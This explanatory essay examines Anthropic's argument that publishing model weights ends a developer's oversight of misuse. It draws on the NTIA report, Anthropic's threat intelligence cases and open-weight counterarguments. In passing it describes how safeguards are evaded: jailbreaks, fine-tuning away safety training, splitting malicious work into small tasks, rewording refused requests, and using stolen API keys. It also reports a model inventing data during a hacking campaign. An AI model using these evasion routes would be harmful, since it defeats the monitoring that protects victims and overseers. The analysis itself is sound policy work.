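# Anthropic's argument that releasing model weights ends oversight of misuse

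## How Anthropic says oversight is lost when weights are released

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. It sells access to Claude through an app and an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. It does not publish Claude's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they determine how it responds to any input. They are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model.

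A hosted model, such as Claude, stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI have released open-weight models, though not always their most advanced ones. Anthropic argues that once a capable model's weights are public, its developer loses oversight because it can no longer see what people do with the model, block or ban a user, or take the model back. The argument is relevant to law as well as company policy. The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024, and there were reports in July 2026 that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

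### One request on a hosted model and on a downloaded copy

Suppose a person with no training in biology wants a model to guide them through producing a dangerous virus.

Someone trying to misuse a hosted model first needs an account, which typically gives the provider an email address, payment details and a network address. Their request then goes to the provider's servers, where the model may refuse it, because developers train models to turn down such requests. Users can sometimes get round a refusal with cleverly worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, so some developers add a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a classifier that the company has run since mid-2025 to catch outputs related to biological weapons. On some models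 it accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering requests.

The provider can log the attempt whether or not the classifier blocks the answer. Forty questions about growing cells from one account in a month may look suspicious, even if each one could pass for coursework. Staff can read the flagged conversations, look for linked accounts and ban the user. They can also use what they learn to update the classifier before the next person tries the same trick. If the model turns out to be much more dangerous than anyone thought, the provider can switch it off for everybody.

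The host's log is more useful for catching misuse when the harmful help takes longer. Amodei expects dangerous help to look like technical support, with the model guiding an unskilled person through problems over weeks or months. Each session would give the host another chance to notice the misuse.

The same person with a downloaded copy needs no account with the developer. The copy includes the trained refusals, since they are part of the weights, but the user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new examples. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites researchers who stripped the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 without hurting its performance. The developer can publish a classifier with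 the weights but cannot make the user run it. Any logs are on the user's own disk, so the developer's staff have no conversations to investigate and no account to ban. They can release a safer version later, but the user can keep running the old one.

Some oversight can remain after release, because the largest open-weight models need data-centre hardware and many people rent it from a cloud company, which has accounts and can act on them. NTIA noted that a model's size and heavy use affect how well legal tools such as takedown requests work, because large, popular models tend to run on commercial infrastructure. But this oversight belongs to the cloud company rather than the developer, and a user who wants to escape it can look for another host or buy machines.

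Hosting a model lets the provider oversee how it is used, but a provider that keeps no logs, or never looks at them, voluntarily gives up most of the oversight steps that are lost when weights are released.

### NTIA's report and the idea of marginal risk

NTIA advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department, acting through NTIA, to consult the public on powerful models with widely available weights. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and published its report that July.

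NTIA's report agrees with Anthropic on the mechanics and lists three consequences of making weights public. Outsiders can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, whether beneficial or harmful. The developer loses control over end users and can no longer see what they do. NTIA writes that developers "cannot rescind access to the weights or perform moderation on model usage". People can also run the model on their own hardware. Removing the files from a distribution site does little once copies exist, because users can share them by other means. NTIA's example is Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

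Running a model locally is also one of the main attractions of open weights, because a hospital or a bank can use the model without sending confidential data to anyone. Local use also prevents the developer from seeing misuse, which is what worries Anthropic, so a developer cannot easily offer this privacy without giving up oversight.

NTIA did not treat hosted models as secure. Users jailbreak them, and some providers let customers fine-tune them through the API, which can also weaken their safeguards. But a host can respond, for example by screening the data customers send or mixing safety examples into their fine-tuning. These measures do not work reliably once the user has the weights.

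None of this settles whether releasing a given model is dangerous. To assess that, NTIA used marginal risk, which is the risk that releasing weights adds to what hosted models and older technology already allow. Under NTIA's version, a risk counts only if it meets three conditions.

- The risk must be greater with the weights public than with the same kind of model kept closed.
- It must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, and from AI models too small to fall under the executive order.
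- It must come from future releases, over and above the models whose weights are already out.

If someone planning a poisoning can get the same help from a search engine as from an open-weight model, the model adds no marginal risk on that point, even if its answer looks unpleasant.

The evidence in 2024 was weak by this standard. NTIA stated that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could already find on the internet. It concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out restrictions in the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the capacity to act on them.

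NTIA acknowledged a gap in this plan. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so proof that a release is dangerous may arrive only when nobody can reverse it. NTIA's partial answer was to watch the leading closed models for early signs of danger, because open models tend to reach similar performance within months or years.

OpenAI (2024), a competitor of Anthropic, made the clearest claim in the consultation about what hosting achieves. It told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if it had released the weights, since the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. NTIA reported the claim but noted that the hackers had chosen closed models, which suggests that adversaries may use them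 even when open ones are available. This partly supports OpenAI's case, because a host can only catch people who use its service, but it also means that keeping weights private does not stop such people from using the models.

### Anthropic's position in 2024

A web search found no Anthropic comment in the docket for this consultation, NTIA-2023-0009, although the company had answered an earlier NTIA consultation on AI accountability in 2023. Anthropic set out its position at the time in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), posted on 25 March, two days before OpenAI's comment.

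The post mainly proposes independent testing of the most powerful models, and it discusses open weights near the end. Anthropic thought the vast majority of AI systems at the time, and perhaps all of them, were safe to release openly, and it credited open research with much of the field's progress. It was worried about later systems. If more capable models could cause serious harm, it argued, developers would have to change what they release at the frontier. Anthropic called the question of whether models could cause such harm a "key and unresolved point".

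Anthropic then compared how two developers would have to respond to the same misuse. A company that found people misusing its hosted model might add classifiers to detect and block the attempts, or allow fine-tuning only for customers whose identity it had checked and whose contracts forbade the misuse. A company that wanted to publish the weights of an equally capable model would have a harder job. It would need to train the model against the misuse, for instance with human or AI feedback on its answers, and make that training survive later fine-tuning on data chosen to undo it. In a footnote, Anthropic said that a technique that made such fine-tuning very hard would let developers release weights with more confidence.

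The comparison depends heavily on timing. The hosted developer reacts after discovering a misuse, while the open developer must finish the defence before release. Anthropic did not say explicitly in the comparison that release is irreversible, but the contrast makes little sense unless it is.

Anthropic also wrote that it "is not an impartial actor here", because it mainly builds proprietary systems, and that it lacked the legitimacy to decide what was acceptable in open ones. It admitted that some of its ideas about open models were prone to regulatory capture, in which a company bends regulation to its own advantage. It proposed that trusted third parties define a narrow set of serious misuses and apply the same tests to hosted and open models. Anthropic still had a conflict of interest, since it helped promote this arrangement, but the outcome would depend on something outsiders can check.

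### Anthropic's position in 2026

By January 2026, Anthropic was describing the danger as less hypothetical. Amodei argued that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that the same person seldom has both. Someone able to release a plague is probably a trained virologist with a career to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people lacks the ability. A model that guides the loner through each step would give the loner that ability.

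Amodei supported this with Anthropic's own tests. As of mid-2025, they suggested that language models might already be giving substantial help in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success". Anthropic therefore released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published rules that tie safeguards and security to what its models can do. Amodei thought models were approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could guide someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

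In describing Claude's protections, Amodei wrote that all models can be jailbroken, and gave this as the reason for having a classifier as a second line of defence. His reasoning matters for open weights because a developer can guarantee this second protection only while it controls the servers.

Anthropic made its fullest statement on open weights in a July 2026 post, after other technology companies had signed a letter defending them and some critics had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei wrote the post, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*. He wrote that open-weight models "potentially" present a higher risk than closed ones for three reasons: it is very difficult to put guardrails on them, it is very difficult to monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw the weights after release. Of the three, he described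 only withdrawing the weights as impossible.

Amodei ranked misuse as his second concern, together with the risk that models have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. His primary concern was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He considered open weights irrelevant to that danger. The most dangerous model might be trained in secret and given directly to an army or a security ministry.

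The ranking helps to explain why he rejected a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using open-weight models would do nothing about misuse, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban would also shield American AI companies from competition, which he said had never been his goal. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Anthropic asked instead for controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The industry proposals he praised would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The testing would have to be global to work, so it would need China's participation.

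Testing before release fits the argument well, because the developer of an open-weight model has no control after that. But the test has to cover more than the model as released. OpenAI argued in 2024 that evaluators should test what an open model can do after a reasonable range of modifications, since a malicious user can fine-tune it. A capability that is acceptable in a model behind a classifier could therefore be unacceptable in one that people can download. Amodei's post does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. If its developer may not publish the weights, mandatory testing would keep some open-weight models off the market, even though Anthropic opposes banning the category. The two positions are consistent, but the dispute with defenders of open weights would then be about where to set the pass mark.

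The largest change across the statements is in how dangerous Anthropic believes current models to be. In March 2024 it described the danger conditionally, while later it cited measurements and explicitly gave irreversibility as a reason. It also went from saying little about bans to saying outright that it does not advocate them. Its remedy remained testing for open and closed models alike, and in July 2026 Amodei still wrote that testing should establish whether open models pose a greater risk. Anthropic did not repeat its 2024 admission of partiality in the same form, and instead denied that its motive was to protect its commercial interests.

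### What the argument depends on

Anthropic does not set its case out as a formal argument, but the case needs four things to be true:

1. The model is dangerous enough for its misuse to matter.
2. Somebody really watches the use of hosted models.
3. Watching leads to action in time to prevent harm.
4. A release cannot be undone.

The strongest claim is that a release can't be undone, and NTIA accepted it. But the software platform GitHub noted in its comment to NTIA that most things people post online stay obscure, so a little-known model may never spread far. This offers little reassurance about a leading model from a famous laboratory, which thousands of people will copy within days.

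Whether a model is dangerous enough has to be judged case by case, and Anthropic says most open-weight models still are not. For the most capable models, Amodei's essay relies on the company's tests, whose results it qualifies with "may" and "perhaps". Those tests bear on open models only because open models are expected to catch up. Amodei also gave what he considered the best objection, that people who want to kill at random may lack the patience for a project of several months or may not be drawn to disease as a weapon. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but that the risk is serious over several years and millions of people.

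The argument assumes that companies monitor the models they host, which hosting alone does not guarantee. Amodei wrote that only some AI companies run classifiers for biological weapons, and that nothing requires them to continue. Because classifiers cost money, he feared that companies would drop them one after another to keep up with cheaper rivals. If a provider does not monitor its hosted model, publishing the weights removes much less oversight and adds less risk. The provider would still lose the ability to start monitoring later or to withdraw the model.

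It is harder to show that providers stop misuse in time than that they detect it. OpenAI disrupted the hacking groups after they had begun using its models, so they had already received some help. A late ban during a long phishing campaign can still spare many victims. Whether it can still help prevent a biological weapon depends on whether the dangerous help comes in one answer or over the weeks that Amodei describes. A banned or refused user may also switch to another model, and if an equally capable open-weight model is already available, the ban may delay them by only an afternoon. That weakens the case for keeping one more set of weights private, although NTIA warned against concluding that it is wise to distribute an unsafe model because equally unsafe ones exist. Only providers hold the records that could show how often monitoring catches misuse early. Anthropic has published information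 from its own records mostly in its threat intelligence reports, which describe misuse of Claude that it found and stopped.

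## What Anthropic's reports on misuse of Claude show

Readers can use Anthropic's four threat intelligence reports to check whether a company that hosts its model notices misuse and stops it in time. The reports came out in April 2025 (titled "March 2025"), August 2025, November 2025 and September 2026. The newest and broadest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation.

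### How Anthropic finds misuse

Anthropic uses classifiers for routine screening, and its Threat Intelligence team looks for misuse that they miss. The team's work is meant to be a "safety net", according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude: March 2025* (2025). The team uses Clio, a tool that finds patterns across large numbers of conversations while protecting users' privacy, and a method that summarises conversations and then summarises the summaries.

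A single request often does not reveal misuse. The hackers in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) split their attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and they claimed to work for security firms. A Russian buyer of restricted goods, described in the 2026 report, asked for supplier lists and draft emails, as any purchasing clerk might. Investigators can see the pattern only when they connect weeks of such requests to one account.

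Anthropic also depends on outsiders for tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted it to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to someone mass-producing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. Such tips are useful to a host because it can look for the account and close it.

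### Operations that Anthropic found in 2025

The main case in the March 2025 report was a business that sold political influence. Its operator used Claude to run more than a hundred fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. Claude wrote replies and decided when each account should like, share or comment on a post. The accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones, though nothing they posted went viral. Anthropic said it found the operation using its analysis tools and classifiers. It banned the operator and used the case to improve its controls. It did not say how long the business had been using Claude.

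Anthropic's August *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes much more damage. One criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude helped decide what to steal and how much to demand, and the ransom demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic found the criminal through "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that investigators went looking rather than responding to an automatic alert. It then banned the accounts, began building a classifier for this kind of activity, added another detection method and gave technical details to partners.

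Through the same kind of hunting, Anthropic found a Chinese hacker or group that had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam. The attackers appear to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. In response, Anthropic added monitoring and shared what it knew with the authorities.

Anthropic also reported that North Korean hackers created four accounts in October 2024, and that automated checks immediately banned two of them. The hackers abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. They had used internet addresses and domains that security researchers had already linked to their campaign. The campaign continued without those accounts, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

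In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it reported publicly in November. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data, so the hackers had to check its results.

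The sustained activity eventually triggered detection, but Anthropic acknowledged that the hackers' cover story had kept them unnoticed for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic did not say when the campaign started. In the ten days after detection, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to catch autonomous attacks earlier. The detection might mean that the methods added after the extortion case were working, but Anthropic does not make that connection.

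### Operations that Anthropic found in 2026

The most serious espionage case in the September 2026 report involved a Russian group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. Anthropic identified more than 20 targets, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group obtained mail records from at least eight organisations and copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. It also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

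All of this happened before Anthropic banned the group. The written account omits how investigators noticed the group and how long it had been using Claude before the ban. Anthropic says only that in each cyber case it stopped the activity, strengthened its safeguards and shared intelligence where appropriate.

Tracking misuse by account can mislead when attackers use stolen API keys. An API key is a secret code that lets software use Claude through a customer's account and at that customer's expense. Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts, stole keys from companies they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and the activity appeared to come from the key's owner. Anthropic banned accounts linked to the group, added detection measures and contacted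 the authorities and victims. In a separate case, a lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics.

None of the misuse cases outside distillation involved Claude Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models; they involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic points to safeguards that greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos will do in a cyberattack, and these may well have helped. But there were also fewer chances to misuse these models, because the public cannot use Mythos and Anthropic launched Fable 5 partway through the period.

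A bird flu case is better evidence that the safeguards matter. A researcher in a country where Anthropic does not offer Claude spent several weeks using it to plan experiments on adapting the virus to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. A host can therefore offer a powerful model to the public while blocking its most dangerous uses.

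### How early the bans came

Anthropic seems best placed to detect misuse early when it involves influence operations. A social media company usually sees a campaign once the posts are circulating, but Anthropic may see the operator planning it and writing the material. One French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible response from real readers.

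Low reach does not always mean low harm, though. Anthropic rates these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how widely a campaign spreads. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* points out that the scale is limited for campaigns that do not need wide exposure. The operator of the influence business in the March 2025 report, for example, wanted long-term engagement rather than viral posts.

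Hackers can do harm within hours. In one case from August 2025, malware samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. In 2026, Anthropic described breaches that took two to three hours. A ban after three weeks comes too late for people already attacked. To protect them, the model or a classifier has to block the request when it arrives.

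Those immediate defences worked unevenly. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller tasks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on potential troublemakers, but after the user reworded the request, it produced guidance naming ten private citizens for police "control". Anthropic said it was using such failures to develop new safeguards and train its models.

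### What happened after the bans

Some users regained access to Claude after Anthropic banned them. In May 2026, Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the network that hid the users' locations. The platform's operator regained access within days, and within weeks was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities.

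The platform's customers also continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep the content of conversations. This protects confidential work, but it also removes records that investigators need, even though the model is hosted. Anthropic now argues that safe access to advanced biological help requires some data retention and checks on who the user is.

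The chikungunya case also shows how hard it can be to decide what counts as misuse. Work on a more dangerous virus can help with vaccines as well as weapons. Anthropic's logs gave it a reason to investigate, but Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). He was concerned because a military institution was involved.

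In other cases, software built with Claude stayed in use after the ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The platform runs on local computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic could cut off Claude's engineering help but could not switch the platform off. The hackers in the November 2025 case appear to have passed their access to victims' networks to other teams. A host that withdraws its model cannot take back the software or stolen data that people have already obtained with the model's help.

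### How much misuse Anthropic misses

The reports do not show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because they cover a selection of the cases it detected and include no total and no estimate of how many it missed. Anthropic chose the March 2025 examples because they clearly illustrated new trends. It describes the 2026 cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says they "aren't typical misuse". A larger number of cases in a later report could mean more misuse, better detection or a longer report.

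The broader enforcement figures that Anthropic publishes elsewhere do not fill this gap. Anthropic reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026) and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It does not divide these totals by type of misuse, and they can include people who broke its terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, as well as criminals. One person can also have many accounts; the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh had 29.

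Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals, up from about 3% in the previous six months. Tens of thousands of people therefore lost access wrongly, but 11% is not the error rate for all bans, because most banned users did not appeal.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) gives a narrower set of figures, based on 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. That is many more than the handful of cases in the threat reports, but it includes only some of the accounts that Anthropic caught.

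The biology part of the September 2026 report comes closest to a systematic search. Anthropic reviewed a month of Claude use that it linked to institutions of adversarial states, and counted about 35 research projects. Most were routine civilian work, though some could also have had harmful uses. A search over a fixed period is more informative than a few striking cases because it gives a count and includes harmless activity. However, this one covers only users whom Anthropic could link to those institutions.

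### Whether the cases support keeping weights private

The cases support part of Anthropic's argument by showing that a host can connect suspicious requests, ban the people making them and use what it learns against later attempts. The developer of a downloaded model can do none of this. The evidence that detection improves safeguards is weaker, because Anthropic lists the classifiers and monitoring it added after each case but does not report how much misuse they later prevented.

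Defenders of open weights can point out that, in the same reports, keeping Claude's weights private did not keep dangerous users away from it. State hackers, criminals and surveillance agencies all used Claude, some of them for months, and several did serious damage before Anthropic stopped them.

The natural reply is that similar misuse of an open-weight model would have left its developer with no record, so nobody could have written such a report. Because misuse of open models remains uncounted, the number of known Claude cases does not show whether hosted models are misused more or less than open ones. Victims and security companies can still find evidence of attacks on the computers that attackers break into. Microsoft published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. But outsiders usually lack the attacker's conversation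 with the model, which can reveal plans and targets before an attack.

Anthropic does not use any of the four reports to argue against open weights. It says it publishes them to help other companies, governments and researchers recognise and counter similar threats. In the November 2025 report, Anthropic justifies releasing models that hackers can misuse by saying that defenders need the same abilities. It comes closest to a case for keeping weights private in the 2026 section on biology, where it concludes that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". A developer could not limit access to approved users after publishing the weights, but Anthropic does not draw that conclusion explicitly. OpenAI had done so from its own cases in its 2024 comment to NTIA.

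### Figures that would make the reports stronger evidence

Anthropic could make its claims about oversight easier to test by publishing a few more figures:

- **Time to detection.** For each case, it could give the dates of the first harmful request, the first alert and the ban. The median and the slowest cases would show how often action comes before serious harm.
- **Missed cases.** Testers could stage misuse campaigns without warning the investigators, and Anthropic could publish how many they caught. Reviewing a random sample of conversations that no system had flagged would also help.
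- **Repeat offending.** It could estimate how many banned operators return within a month or a year. Counting people or organisations would be more useful than counting accounts.
- **Type and source.** It could divide bans by kind of misuse and say whether a classifier, an investigator or an outside tip led to each one.

An independent auditor would need to check these figures, since Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that hosting works. Even audited figures would measure only how well Anthropic oversees Claude. Comparing Claude with open-weight models would also require evidence about how people misuse downloaded copies, which investigators would have to gather from victims, seized computers and criminal forums.

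## The case for open weights, and Anthropic's replies

Most supporters of open weights accept that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model after publishing its weights. They disagree with Anthropic about how much extra harm this causes, and they argue that open models offer defenders and researchers benefits that hosted models cannot.

### Marginal risk, one threat at a time

A few months before NTIA applied the idea of marginal risk, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to assess it. The 25 authors worked at universities such as Princeton and Stanford and at organisations including Hugging Face, Meta and GitHub. They agree with Anthropic that open models are harder to monitor and impossible to recall, but argue that this matters only where it creates marginal risk. They propose six steps for each kind of misuse:

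1. Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the added harm.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

An email filter can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so an open model that writes such messages may add less harm than it first appears to.

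Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, the six could not show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make them wrong. The exception concerned child sexual abuse material, according to a comment to NTIA published by Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred AI. The comment's 21 signers, several of whom had co-written the Kapoor paper, thought that anyone who calls the risks of open models unique should show how they differ from those of search engines, Wikipedia and closed models. They suggested that the best place to stop some harms may be downstream of the model, for example on the platforms where people share abusive images.

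The framework can also count against openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for non-consensual sexual images of real people, which already had victims. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, run them on a laptop and easily get round the guardrails.

They rated the risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Security teams run the same searches to protect their own systems, so a host cannot easily tell an attacker from a defender. But they based this rating on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

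That second assumption looks weaker now. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each. The low rating from 2024 therefore needs to be reassessed.

Anthropic comes close to accepting the marginal-risk standard, since Amodei wants testing to establish whether open models add risk. The disagreement is mainly about timing. The Stanford signers wanted substantial evidence before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers. Anthropic wants the government to require tests before release, because nobody can recall the weights if evidence of danger appears later. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their framework cannot settle release decisions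 alone, since it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen risks. Unforeseen risks are a bigger problem when nobody can reverse the release.

### Displacement: a worked example

The value of a ban depends on what the banned user does next. The following numbers are invented, and only illustrate how displacement works.

Suppose misuse of a hosted model would do 100 units of harm if nobody intervened. The host detects the users responsible for 60% of it and bans them after they have done half of their harm. Oversight then prevents 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 units. The other 70 units still occur, 40 from users the host never detects and 30 from detected users before their bans.

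If half of the banned users switch to an equally capable open-weight model, 15 of the 30 units of harm prevented by oversight will still occur. If all of them switch, oversight prevents nothing. With a weaker open model, only part of the harm would still occur, as in the last row of the table.

| What the banned users do | Units of harm prevented |
|---|---|
| All stop | 30 |
| Half continue with an equally able open model | 15 |
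| All continue with an equally able open model | 0 |
| All continue with a weaker open model that allows 40% of the remaining harm | 18 |

The example leaves out requests that a classifier blocks immediately and people who never try to misuse the model because they expect the host to catch them. Displacement can also reduce the benefit of blocking, because a refused user can go elsewhere.

Displacement is a strong argument against restricting a model that is no better than the open models already available. It is much weaker for a model that would become the most capable open one, because releasing that model would give banned users of every hosted service a better alternative, moving the outcome from the last row of the table towards zero.

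Anthropic's own cases suggest that not everyone blocked from misusing Claude switches to an open model. The operator of the banned virology platform, for example, returned to Claude under new identities, which would have been unnecessary if an open model had worked just as well.

### How far open models are behind

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the argument about displacement harder to dismiss. Moonshot launched it as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader comparison of text models while costing 40% less.

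The size of the gap depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind on its release in November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the gap grows every day until a better open model appears. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures may understate the gap, since companies can have stronger unreleased models. Epoch AI found in May 2026, using its own general index, that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January.

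Open models are further behind on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested Kimi K3 together. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the leading models did so for about half of the flaws. Kimi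 K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this offensive work.

For everyday misuse, such as writing scam messages, a banned user probably loses little by switching to an open model. For the hardest cyberattacks, leading closed models still have abilities that open models lack, but perhaps only for half a year. AISI describes this interval as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The value of keeping weights private therefore depends on whether defenders use that time.

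AISI warned against applying its cyber results to other abilities, so they are weak evidence about the gap in biology, the area that worries Anthropic most. CAISI did compare safeguards, and found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

Amodei's answer to displacement is to widen the gap between American and Chinese models. In his July 2026 post for Anthropic, he argued that industrial-scale distillation can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones. He wrote that restricting chips would indirectly reduce misuse by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. If this worked, fewer banned users would find an equally able replacement. It would not affect open models already released, or stop an American company from publishing a leading model.

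### The July 2026 letter

Reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models prompted an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026. PPC Land counted 77 signatory organisations at the start. There were 235 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and a later list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) has about 270. The later list includes Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Mistral AI, Hugging Face and OpenAI, which joined after the launch. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed, but Anthropic did not.

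The signers asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also wanted the law to treat distillation as a legitimate technique and deal separately with unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

The letter's signers concede Anthropic's main premise, writing that "the weights are beyond the original developer's control" once released and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They nevertheless make two arguments that openness improves safety.

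The first argument is that outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. The signers compared this with open-source software, where many people can inspect the code and fix mistakes. Independent evidence supports part of the claim. AISI says that some kinds of safety research, including some of its own, require access to the weights. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but note that other research also needs the training data, which developers of open models often keep private.

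The comparison with software is weaker when the danger is deliberate misuse. A company that installs a security fix protects itself, even if attackers keep the old code. But when researchers make a safer version of an open model, an attacker can keep using the unsafe one. Open research can still improve the next model and help the many users who want safe models.

The second argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect and respond to attacks. Many defenders cannot get the strongest closed models. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos after announcing its unprecedented hacking abilities in April 2026. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* called the current approach excessive and probably counterproductive for security in the long run.

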